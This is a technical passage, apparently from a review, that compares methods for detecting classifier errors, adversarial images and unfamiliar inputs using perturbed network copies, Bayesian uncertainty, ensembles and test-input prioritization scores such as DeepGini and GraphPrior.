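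This result follows from the boundary argument. An attack that stops just across the boundary leaves two classes almost tied, and a single run is enough to detect that. The FGSM images in this study also fitted the pattern, with an average gap of 0.10 or less. Perturbed copies would be more useful against attacks that go well past the boundary, but LCR did worst on those attacks in Wang and colleagues' photograph experiments.

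### The sequential test

The sequential test that Wang and colleagues used to turn LCR into a decision is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It weighs two hypotheses about the true label change rate r:

- H0: r is above a threshold h, so the input is suspicious.
- H1: r is at or below h, so the input is normal.

The threshold h is set from correct predictions because the label change rate of a future attack is unknown. At the most sensitive setting, h is the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average label change rate of correct predictions. For activation inverse on photographs, that is 5.05% + 0.91% = 5.96%. Multiplying h by 2 or 3 reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected.

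The 10% on either side of the threshold, from p1 = 5.36% to p0 = 6.56%, is an indifference region, where the test treats either verdict as acceptable. After n copies, of which z changed the label, the likelihood ratio is

L = p1^z (1 − p1)^(n − z) / (p0^z (1 − p0)^(n − z))

The test flags the input once L falls to β / (1 − α) = 0.053 and accepts it once L reaches (1 − β) / α = 19, where α and β are the permitted error rates, both 5%. Here is how it might go for two invented images:

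| Image | Copies run | Label changes | L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.48 | continue |
| A | 20 | 9 | 0.19 | continue |
| A | 34 | 16 | 0.051 | flag |
| B | 100 | 1 | 2.9 | continue |
| B | 200 | 1 | 10.2 | continue |
| B | 250 | 1 | 19.2 | accept |

Images inside the indifference region take much longer to test. If an image's true rate is exactly 5.96%, the steps up and down nearly cancel, and the test needs about 3,400 copies on average, far more than the 500 that Wang and colleagues had made for each setting.

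The 5% error limits apply to whether r exceeds h, not to whether the prediction is wrong. A correct prediction with a true rate of 20% is unstable, so the test should put it above the threshold, but flagging it is still a false alarm.

### Detection accuracy and false alarms

At the most sensitive setting, the four operators gave these results:

| Operator | MNIST: attacked flagged | MNIST: correct accepted | MNIST: copies | CIFAR-10: attacked flagged | CIFAR-10: correct accepted | CIFAR-10: copies |
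|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 96.4% | 89.7% | 74 | 90.6% | 74.0% | 86 |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 90.8% | 76 | 85.5% | 79.3% | 122 |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 92.9% | 105 | 74.8% | 81.6% | 176 |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 94.7% | 145 | 56.6% | 84.6% | 303 |

The "attacked" columns average over the attacks and also include ordinary mistakes. The number of copies is the average that the test needed for these inputs.

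Activation inverse caught the most attacks but also raised the most false alarms, on 10.3% of correct predictions for digits and 26% for photographs. Attacks are presumably rare in most uses, which makes the false alarms matter more. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 photographs are attacked and the network classifies all the others correctly. Activation inverse would flag about 91 attacked photographs and 2,574 normal ones, so only 3.4% of the photographs it flagged would have been attacked.

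### Running time

The time per input depends mostly on whether the copies already exist. With activation inverse, making the 86 copies needed for a typical attacked photograph would take 23 minutes, but running an image through 86 stored copies takes about 0.026 seconds. For digits, making the 74 copies would take 7.6 minutes, while running stored copies would take 0.05 seconds.

Normal inputs take longer to check. Zhao and colleagues, who included two members of Wang's group, needed an average of 463 copies to check a normal digit and 376 to check a normal photograph. At Wang and colleagues' speeds, these checks would take about 0.32 and 0.11 seconds with stored copies. The delay may be tolerable, but checking a normal photograph takes 376 times as much computation as classifying it.

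Zhao and colleagues' own detector attacks every incoming image again and counts the steps until its label changes, on the assumption that an image near the decision boundary needs few. Using repeated small FGSM steps, it had a higher AUROC than LCR in all nine combinations of attack and data tested. It also needed fewer steps, 148 for a normal digit and 65 for a normal photograph. But each step requires a backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs. On that estimate, the method needs roughly half as much computation as LCR for photographs and almost as much for digits.

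### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose inputs that are not near the decision boundary, so good results on a fixed set of attacks do not show that the detector is secure. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* that perturbation-based defences gave almost no protection against attackers who knew about them unless the network was trained with the perturbations.

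A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt strong claims for detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2. Given an altered image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class. The search always succeeds because the original image is within range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector's guarantee ensures that the class is right.

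The search is far too slow to use, but the proof offers a way to check a detector's reported results. Robust classifiers are hard to build, so if the results imply an extremely robust one, the detector is probably weaker than reported. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

### Ranking attacked inputs for testing

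Testers also attack networks to find weaknesses before others do. Running every altered image through a network can take a lot of resources, so Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, used perturbed copies to choose the images most likely to fool a network whose inner workings are hidden. They trained a small stand-in network to imitate the hidden one's answers and made perturbed copies of the stand-in. To rank the altered images, they ran the sequential test on each one and compared how early the test selected them. They capped the number of copies so that the test would not run indefinitely on images near the threshold.

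The experiments covered two networks, two attacks (FGSM and JSMA), three mutation operators, and images of digits and clothing. The main measure was the number of errors in the selected subset, divided by the subset's size or the total number of errors, whichever was smaller. The method had the highest score in 12 of the 24 combinations. Its average score was 0.911, below the 0.924 for ranking by the highest class probability. However, that baseline needs the hidden network's probabilities, while the stand-in needs only the hidden network's labels.

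Random selection averaged 0.890, which makes all these scores less impressive. Only 25% to 42% of the altered images fooled the networks, so random selection can score that high only by including about nine-tenths of all the images. Two of the baseline scores are also above 1, which the definition does not allow.

Another measure tested whether the errors came early in the ranking, and a random order has an expected score of 0.5. Rahman and Eisty's method scored between 0.494 and 0.505 in every combination, so its ranking of the images had almost no relation to which of them fooled the network.

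## Perturbed copies as a measure of uncertainty about the weights

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the size and kind of weight change themselves. Bayesian statistics offers a way to derive both from the training data. A network with millions of weights can usually fit its training data with many weight settings, and a training run finds only one of them. If other settings fit the data about as well but classify a new image differently, the data are not enough to determine what that image shows. Under this interpretation, a perturbed copy represents another network that could fit the same data, and disagreement among the copies measures the uncertainty that remains after training.

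### The posterior and the averaged prediction

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution p(w) over weight settings w that usually favours small weights. The training data D turn the prior into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels, and p(D) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The posterior is high for weights that fit the labels well and that the prior does not rule out.

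To classify a new image, a Bayesian predictor averages the class probabilities given by all weight settings, each weighted by the setting's posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so practical methods draw M settings from an approximate posterior, run the image through the network with each one, and average the resulting class probabilities p_1 to p_M into a prediction p̄.

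The averaged prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, so that even the right weights would leave the label in doubt (aleatoric uncertainty), or the data may leave the right weights in doubt (epistemic uncertainty). With H for entropy, the two parts add up to the total:

H(p̄) = (H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)) / M + I

The average entropy measures the noise in the data. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights, meaning how much knowing the right weights would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the label. With two copies, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. Here are four invented images with two possible classes, cat and dog, and two equally plausible copies:

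| Image | Copy 1: cat | Copy 2: cat | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

Both copies split the probability evenly between the labels for image A, so all of its uncertainty is noise. For image B, each copy assigns a probability near 1 to a different label, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about the weights. The copies give image C the same label but with different probabilities, which produces a small mutual information. If image D actually shows a dog, both copies give it the same wrong label with high probability, and neither part of the uncertainty reveals the error.

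Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, relate mutual information to log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gives to the right class. They call the extra log loss from not knowing the right weights "regret". If the posterior is correct, mutual information is the expected regret. In their example, people split evenly between cat and dog on one image, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. Its expected loss is 0.69, but its regret is zero because no classifier could do better. On a second image everyone sees a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its whole loss of 0.60 is regret.

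A system that abstains to reduce its expected loss should reject the first image before the second, even though the regret on the first is zero. The ideal score for this purpose is therefore the sum of both parts. Mutual information alone leaves out errors caused by ambiguous inputs.

### Letting the data choose the noise

Adding equally strong noise to every weight treats all directions of change as equally plausible. The Laplace approximation instead fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, with less noise where the training data constrain the weights more. Along a direction in which the total training loss has curvature h, the variance of the noise is 1 / (h + λ), where λ is the strength of the prior. In the flip-probability formula, Φ(−m / (s|g|)), the shift s|g| then becomes

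√(g_1² / (h_1 + λ) + g_2² / (h_2 + λ) + …)

where g_1, g_2 and so on are the parts of the gradient along directions with curvatures h_1, h_2 and so on.

Data-based noise can distinguish two inputs that have the same flip probability under equal noise. For example, two inputs with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 100 both have a flip probability of 2.3% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. If the first input's gradient lies along a direction where h + λ is 1,000,000, data-based noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in that direction, and the label almost never flips. If the second input's gradient lies along a direction where h + λ is 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the flip probability is still 2.3%. Data-based noise also removes most of the rescaling problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by 10 divides the curvature by 100, which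 makes the noise ten times larger, apart from the effect of the prior.

The full curvature matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so implementations simplify it. *Evidential Transformation Network* applied the Laplace approximation only to the last layer on CIFAR-10, with a compressed curvature matrix, and kept only the matrix's diagonal on ImageNet. Both versions used 20 draws. The method needs no retraining, and a last-layer version can compute an image's features once and reuse them for every draw.

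Madras, Atwood and D'Amour proposed local ensembles, which use the same curvature without making perturbed copies of the network. The method finds the directions in weight space along which the training loss curves most, removes the components of a prediction's gradient along those directions, and uses the length of what remains as the score. A large score means that changing the weights could alter the prediction while hardly affecting the training loss. The user chooses how many directions to remove instead of a noise level. Finding the directions takes many passes over the training data but is done only once, and each new input then needs a single backward pass.

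Stochastic weight averaging with a Gaussian (SWAG) gets its noise from the training process. After ordinary training, the network continues to train at a constant learning rate, so its weights keep moving around the solution. SWAG records snapshots of the weights, fits a normal distribution to them and draws copies from it. Paplhám and colleagues trained for 40 more epochs (passes through the training data), took a snapshot after each and drew 30 copies. This added a fifth to the training time of their CIFAR-10 networks, which had already trained for 200 epochs. The noise depends on the learning rate as well as the data, because the learning rate affects how far the weights move. On some datasets, the researchers tuned it with validation images.

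Dropout is a common training technique that sets each output of a layer to zero with a fixed probability, which discourages the network from relying on any single neuron. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during prediction and averages many runs. Zeroing an output has the same effect as zeroing all the weights that multiply it, so each run is a perturbed copy. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) showed that training with dropout can be read as fitting an approximate posterior. The method needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but it typically takes 20 to 100 runs per image. Its noise level is the dropout rate, which does not shrink as the training data grow, although a posterior should narrow. A variant called DropConnect zeroes individual weights, so it is the closest to a mutation operator.

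A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of training images, so it doesn't require perturbing trained weights. It has no noise level to set, but training time, storage and prediction time all grow with the number of networks. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used ensembles of ten in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Their ensemble-based models took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single model.

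### Copies around one solution and separately trained networks

Separate training matters because the weight settings that fit the data well lie in many separate regions, called modes. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes standard SWAG as confined to one mode and deep ensembles as exploring several. The Laplace approximation and local ensembles also stay around one solution by design. MultiSWAG combines SWAG runs from several separately trained networks, which multiplies the training compute by the number of runs.

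A confident error can be very stable within one mode and still depend on chance events in training. In the earlier example of an error with a margin of 4, only 0.003% of the perturbed copies would change the label. But if 40% of separately trained networks would classify the same image correctly, the chance that at least one of five such networks does so is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Ensembles are less useful when the error comes from a false association in the training data, such as cows with grass. Most separately trained networks will probably learn that association, and an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share.

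Hofman and colleagues also tested an ensemble that needs less computation because its members share one set of features and only the last layer is trained ten separate times. They used disagreement among the ten layers to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images of other classes. The AUROC was 0.502, no better than guessing, compared with 0.901 for ten separate networks. On a similar ImageNet test, the shared-feature ensemble reached 0.681 and the separate networks 0.783. The ten last layers rarely disagreed, presumably because they all relied on the same features. These results show how much diversity is lost when copies share most of a network, although the tests concern unfamiliar images rather than errors.

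### Do these methods detect errors better than confidence?

Jaeger and colleagues included Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 runs per image, in their large comparison of error-detection methods. These are the AUROC values for detecting wrong predictions by convolutional networks, the standard type of image network before vision transformers:

| Images | Highest probability, one run | Highest probability, dropout average | Mutual information, dropout |
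|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| Everyday objects | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.933 |
| House numbers | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.926 |

Averaging the runs raised AUROC slightly on all five collections, and from 0.892 to 0.906 on a sixth collection, of tissue slides. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement between runs, did worse than the averaged confidence on all of the first five. On four of them, it also did worse than the highest probability from a single run. The two dropout columns cover the same networks and errors, but the single-run column includes some networks trained without dropout, whose accuracy was up to 1.2 percentage points lower.

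Part of dropout's benefit comes from better predictions rather than better error detection. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout lowered the average error rate among accepted predictions (AURC) from 9.3% to 8.1%. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.0%, while error detection hardly changed (AUROC went from 0.865 to 0.866).

For vision transformers, dropout raised AUROC from 0.949 to 0.960 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.865 to 0.845 on wildlife photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AURC rose from 1.0% to 1.8%. Jaeger and colleagues had selected a much higher learning rate for the dropout version on CIFAR-10, so the difference on corrupted images may come from training rather than the random runs.

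Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods in 2026, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They ranked predictions by total uncertainty where a method defined it, and measured the average accuracy of the accepted predictions over all possible rejection rates. Subtracting their results from 100% gives the average error rate:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 7.3% | 0.7% |
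| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| DropConnect | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Laplace approximation | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| Noise level learned for each weight | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Ten last layers, shared features | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 6.5% | 0.3% |

The deep ensemble was the only method in the table that clearly beat the single network on both datasets. Dropout and DropConnect did worse on both, even with 100 runs per image. Their dropout rate of 0.5 may have been too high for these networks. The ten networks in the ImageNet ensemble were not fully independent, because they all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training.

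The error rates in the table depend on accuracy as well as ranking, and deep ensembles tend to be more accurate. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks was 95.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for Monte Carlo dropout. Another part of Hofman and colleagues' benchmark suggests that accuracy explains much of the advantage. When methods chose which CIFAR-10 images to add to the training set, ensembles that chose at random matched a single network that chose by margin. The ensemble's lower error rate is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that disagreement identifies errors that confidence misses.

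Paplhám and colleagues separated disagreement from average entropy on the CIFAR-10 test images, each of which has about fifty human labels. They measured how well each part ranked the images by expected log loss and by regret, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one:

| Method | Loss: mutual information | Loss: average entropy | Regret: mutual information | Regret: average entropy |
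|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.217 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.495 | 0.462 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.506 | 0.495 | 0.476 | 0.466 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.532 | 0.540 | 0.501 |

Average entropy gave the better ranking in every row, even for regret, which mutual information is supposed to estimate. The copies' average confidence therefore predicted the harm from not knowing the right weights better than their disagreement did. The two measures also ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.95, so neither adds much to the other. Log loss differs from misclassification because it also penalises correct predictions made with low confidence, but these results agree with Jaeger and colleagues' AUROC values, where averaged confidence also beat mutual information.

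These comparisons show that better-founded noise is not enough to make disagreement a better error signal than the original network's confidence. None of them tests whether combining the two can improve on confidence alone.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test these methods on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data and in most tests belong to none of the classes the network was trained to recognize. For example, a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles might receive a picture of a chair. Detecting such pictures is useful because any answer would be wrong. But the network may also misclassify a blurred picture of a cat that looks just like many training images, and it may correctly classify a cat in unfamiliar lighting.

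The usual test mixes familiar and unfamiliar images and measures how well a score separates them. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this rewards a method for accepting familiar images even when the classifier mislabels them. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal score for this test is the ratio of how common an input is in the unfamiliar data to how common it is in the familiar data, which does not depend on the classifier's predictions or the true labels.

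A method can therefore do well on one task and badly on the other. Jaeger and colleagues tested a score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this score was better than the highest probability at detecting CIFAR-100 images (AUROC 0.982 versus 0.972), but worse at detecting errors on CIFAR-10 (0.904 versus 0.949). Similarly, in Hofman and colleagues' results, the Laplace approximation had a higher error rate among accepted ImageNet predictions than the single network, but raised AUROC for detecting clearly unfamiliar images from 0.779 to 0.821. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs make errors on familiar ones harder to detect, because they lower the network's confidence in its correct predictions.

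The choice of disagreement measure also matters more for unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues replaced mutual information with a measure that is zero whenever all the copies predict the same class, as LCR would be. AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.838 to 0.608 for dropout, from 0.868 to 0.689 for the Laplace approximation and from 0.901 to 0.799 for the deep ensemble. Copies usually agree on the label even for unfamiliar images, so counting only label changes discards much of the signal. The choice of measure made almost no difference in the error-detection test, but that test used total uncertainty, which includes the copies' ordinary confidence.

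Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, perturbed weights specifically to detect unfamiliar images. For each class, WeiPer replaces the weights w in the network's last layer with

w + δ × |w| × η / |η|

where η is a random direction, |w| and |η| are lengths, and δ sets the size of the change. Because a random direction is almost at right angles to w when there are hundreds of features, the change turns w by an angle of about arctan(δ). A δ of 0.5, for example, turns it by about 27 degrees. The simplest version of the method makes many perturbed last layers, computes the highest class probability with each, and averages them.

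Granz and colleagues turn the weights because the features of unfamiliar images often extend in a cone shape into the region of a known class, and viewing the features from a slightly different angle can separate the two better. In one example, they set a threshold that only the top 5% of CIFAR-10 images exceeded. With the original weights for one class, 1.34% of CIFAR-100 images also exceeded it, but with one perturbed version of those weights, only 0.79% did. Random directions unrelated to any class often failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

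The full version also compares the distribution of an image's features and perturbed scores with the average distribution for training images. It outperformed all competing methods on two of eight benchmarks and did best on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Neither version compares the perturbed label with the original one. As with any random noise on the last layer, the typical shift in a given class's score depends on the image only through the length of its feature vector.

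WeiPer perturbs only the last layer, so it runs the rest of the network once per image and needs little extra computation, but it can take a lot of memory. A hundred perturbed copies of ResNet-50's last layer, which maps 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, would contain about 205 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the whole network.

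## Choosing which test inputs to label first

Hundreds of extra runs per image are a heavy burden for a classifier in daily use, but they can cost little compared with human labour. A team testing a classifier often has many unlabelled inputs, such as photographs from users, and must pay people to label them before it knows which predictions were wrong. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepGini* that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. Misclassified inputs reveal most about what needs fixing, so the team wants to label those first. Software testers call this task test input prioritization. It requires ranking the inputs without labels, which can be done using either confidence or stability.

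### The average percentage of faults detected

The usual measure of such a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which counts each misclassified input as one fault. Suppose the team labels n inputs in ranked order and finds k errors, at positions o_1 to o_k. Then

APFD = 1 − (o_1 + … + o_k) / (kn) + 1 / (2n)

This is the area under the curve that plots the share of errors found against the share of inputs labelled. The five predictions from the first section had error scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, and those at 0.6 and 0.2 were wrong. Labelling them in that order finds the errors at positions 1 and 3:

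| Order of labelling | Positions of the errors | APFD | Normalised APFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by error score | 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| Best possible | 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Worst possible | 4 and 5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Even a perfect ranking can't reach 1, because finding the errors takes some labelling. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. For the example, this gives (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.83, which is also the AUROC of the list. The two always agree, because both depend only on how many pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction are in the right order. For a network with error rate e, the raw score is

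APFD = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC

A raw APFD of 0.71 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71 for a network that misclassifies 1% of inputs, but 0.80 for one that misclassifies 31%.

### DeepGini and plain confidence

DeepGini is a score that Feng and colleagues calculate from one ordinary run of the network:

DeepGini = 1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²)

If someone drew two classes at random according to the network's probabilities, this would be the chance that they differ. The cat picture, with probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, scores 0.43. The study's own example has four inputs and three classes. The last two columns add the scores that the same probabilities give under the simplest confidence measures:

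| Input | Probabilities | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

All three scores put these inputs in the same order, but they can disagree on others. An input with probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 is more uncertain by DeepGini than one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0 (0.60 versus 0.50), but less uncertain by highest probability (0.55 versus 0.5).

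On handwritten digits, DeepGini reached a normalised APFD of 0.984 and took less than half a second to rank 10,000 images. Feng and colleagues compared it with coverage methods, which give priority to inputs that activate many neurons or produce unusual activity inside the network. The best of these methods reached 0.658. They did not test the highest probability as a score, and they regarded entropy as almost equivalent to their own score.

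That left open whether the formula mattered. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings on four datasets, training 100 networks for each. These are the average APFD values on the ordinary test inputs:

| Ranking | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.709 | 0.735 |
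| Highest probability | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.735 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.706 | 0.735 |
| Entropy | 0.982 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Disagreement between dropout runs | 0.974 | 0.837 | – | 0.604 |
| Distance from training activity | 0.925 | 0.767 | 0.612 | 0.662 |

DeepGini had no statistically significant advantage over the highest probability. The four confidence scores are identical for film reviews because the reviews have only two classes, positive and negative. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 69% accurate, so if these APFD values are not normalised, 0.708 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80.

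None of the 39 rankings came from mutation testing, but the dropout ranking is close to LCR. Weiss and Tonella ran each input 200 times with random neuron outputs switched off, and scored it by the share of runs that disagreed with the most common label. On ordinary inputs, ranking by this score did worse than ranking by the model's highest class probability on all three datasets where they could test it. On digits, it also took 221 seconds instead of about one. Ties between stable inputs may partly explain the worse rankings.

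Dropout did better on some harder test sets, to which the researchers had added corrupted inputs such as blurred or noisy images. It scored 0.906 on digits and 0.731 on clothing, compared with 0.881 and 0.723 for the highest probability. On film reviews, where the corruptions were typing errors and wrongly substituted words, dropout was still far behind, with 0.566 against 0.689. The researchers used corrupted inputs instead of the adversarial ones that Feng and colleagues had used, because attacks that leave near-ties between classes favour confidence scores. DeepGini scored above 0.98 on digits with adversarial images added, but only 0.878 with corrupted ones.

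A team may also want labels to retrain the network, and for this purpose the choice of ranking hardly mattered. Adding randomly chosen inputs to the training data raised accuracy on the harder clothing test from 72.2% to 75.2%. Choosing the inputs by highest probability raised it to 76.6%, and by dropout disagreement to 76.7%.

### From judging tests to ranking inputs

In ordinary software, mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. Suppose a shop's program gives a discount on orders over £100. A mutant, which is a copy of the program with a planted fault, gives the discount on orders of £100 or more. A test with an order of £150 gets the same result from both programs, so it misses the fault. A test with an order of exactly £100 gets different results and "kills" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, and a low score means the programmers should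 write more tests.

Mutation-based prioritization uses the mutants to judge individual inputs. It assumes that an input that kills many mutants is more likely to expose a real fault in the original network. To kill a mutant, an input only has to receive a different label from it than from the original network, as in LCR.

Mutation testing does not require this assumption. The £100 order kills the mutant because it falls exactly on the boundary where the two rules differ, but the original program may still handle it correctly. This is not a problem in ordinary software, because the programmers know the right result and only want tests that would detect a fault. Ranking unlabelled inputs this way works only if the network misclassifies inputs near such a boundary more often than others.

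PRIMA, which appeared in 2021, combines perturbations of the network with perturbations of the input in four steps:

1. It applies a series of mutation rules to the trained network and runs each test input through the resulting copies.
2. It applies other rules to the input itself and runs the altered versions through the original network.
3. It records how the predictions changed under each rule and turns the results into a list of numbers, called features, for every input.
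4. A ranking program, trained on inputs whose correct labels are known, combines the features into one score.

The fourth step matters because the two kinds of label change may not be equally informative. One photograph might change label on 30 of 100 perturbed copies of the network and on 5 of 100 altered versions of the image, while another changes on 5 copies and 30 versions. Adding up the changes gives both a score of 35. A trained ranker can learn from labelled examples which kind of change accompanies errors more often.

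The PRIMA experiments covered 36 combinations of data, network and training method. PRIMA's average improvement over existing methods ranged from 8.5% to 131%, depending on the method compared, and it also worked on four scene-recognition networks at a large car manufacturer. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much changing the weights, changing the inputs and training the ranker on labels each contributed. In Wang and colleagues' 2018 results, weight changes and input changes detected ordinary mistakes about equally well, which suggests that the two sets of features may overlap considerably.

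MLPrior applies the idea to classical classifiers, which teams often use on tabular data instead of images. According to *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026), MLPrior also trains a ranker, using both mutation features and an estimate of how close each input is to the decision boundary. Closeness to the boundary can improve a ranking without any mutants, so an improvement from combining the two does not by itself show that mutation helped.

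### A plain count against confidence

The clearest comparison between counting mutants and using confidence comes from graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each point's neighbours as well as its own features. *GraphPrior* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2023) first ranked these points by how many mutants changed the prediction, without training a ranker. It then trained five rankers to weight some mutants more than others. The best was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees.

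The tests covered four datasets and four types of graph network, with ten training runs for each combination. Averaging the published results over the four types gives these normalised APFD values, which are equivalent to AUROC:

| Dataset | Highest probability | Count of mutants | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer (scientific papers) | 0.686 | 0.715 | 0.694 |
| Cora (machine-learning papers) | 0.757 | 0.807 | 0.803 |
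| LastFM (users of a music site) | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.803 |
| PubMed (papers on diabetes) | 0.675 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| Average | 0.714 | 0.748 | 0.766 |

The plain count beat every confidence score in 14 of the 16 combinations. DeepGini averaged only 0.677 here, below the average for the highest probability. The count's advantage was greatest at the front of the list, which matters most to a team that can afford to label only a few inputs. The first 10% of inputs contained 35% of the errors when ranked by the count and 26% when ranked by the highest probability. Over the first 70% of inputs, confidence was slightly ahead, with 92% of the errors against 91% for the count.

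This is better evidence for disagreement than anything on image classifiers, but it isn't evidence about small weight changes. Dang and colleagues made their mutants by changing training settings, such as the number of passes through the data or the size of the hidden layers, and retraining the network. Each mutant therefore resembles a member of a deep ensemble more than a perturbed copy. At least 90% of the mutants that contributed most to the ranking had a different hidden layer size, and perturbing trained weights can't make layers larger.

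Confidence also detected errors less well on these data, with an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with about 0.92 for the CIFAR-10 networks in earlier sections, so a second signal had more room to improve on it. When the researchers altered the links in the graphs to cause errors, the count's average lead over confidence shrank to less than one percentage point (0.718 against 0.711).

It is less clear how much the trained rankers add. The random forest improved on the count by 0.018 on average, but it gained 0.07 on the music site and lost 0.02 on CiteSeer. Another ranker, a small neural network, scored 0.734 overall, which was worse than the plain count. The rankers learned from the training part of each dataset, where the graph network's errors may differ from those it makes on new inputs.

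The random forest also learned from labelled errors, which none of the competing scores did, so its 0.052 gain over the highest probability can't all be due to stability. A fair test would train the same ranker on the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities and the entropy, then add the mutant results to see whether the ranking improves. Dang and colleagues didn't include such a ranker in their comparison. The plain count's gain of 0.034 doesn't have this problem, because the count needs no labels.

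Making the mutants took about 35 minutes on average and ranking the inputs took another 40 seconds, whereas ranking by confidence took less than a second. That delay would rule out most real-time uses, but it matters little to a team about to spend days labelling. Perturbing trained weights would avoid the retraining, but the resulting mutants might lack the diversity that made these ones useful.

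### Comparing two versions of a network

Some teams already have a second network, so they don't need to make mutants. Networks for mobile phones, for example, are often compressed versions of larger ones, with weights rounded from, say, 32 bits to 8. *PriCod* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between the original and compressed networks to find the compressed network's errors.

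For each input, PriCod calculates 17 measures of how far apart the outputs of the original and compressed networks are. One, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences in probability. If the original network gives cat, dog and bird probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the compressed one gives 0.510, 0.470 and 0.020, the distance is 0.195 + 0.210 + 0.015 = 0.42. PriCod joins these measures to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input and may indicate how close it is to the decision boundary. A trained model then estimates the probability that the compressed network is wrong.

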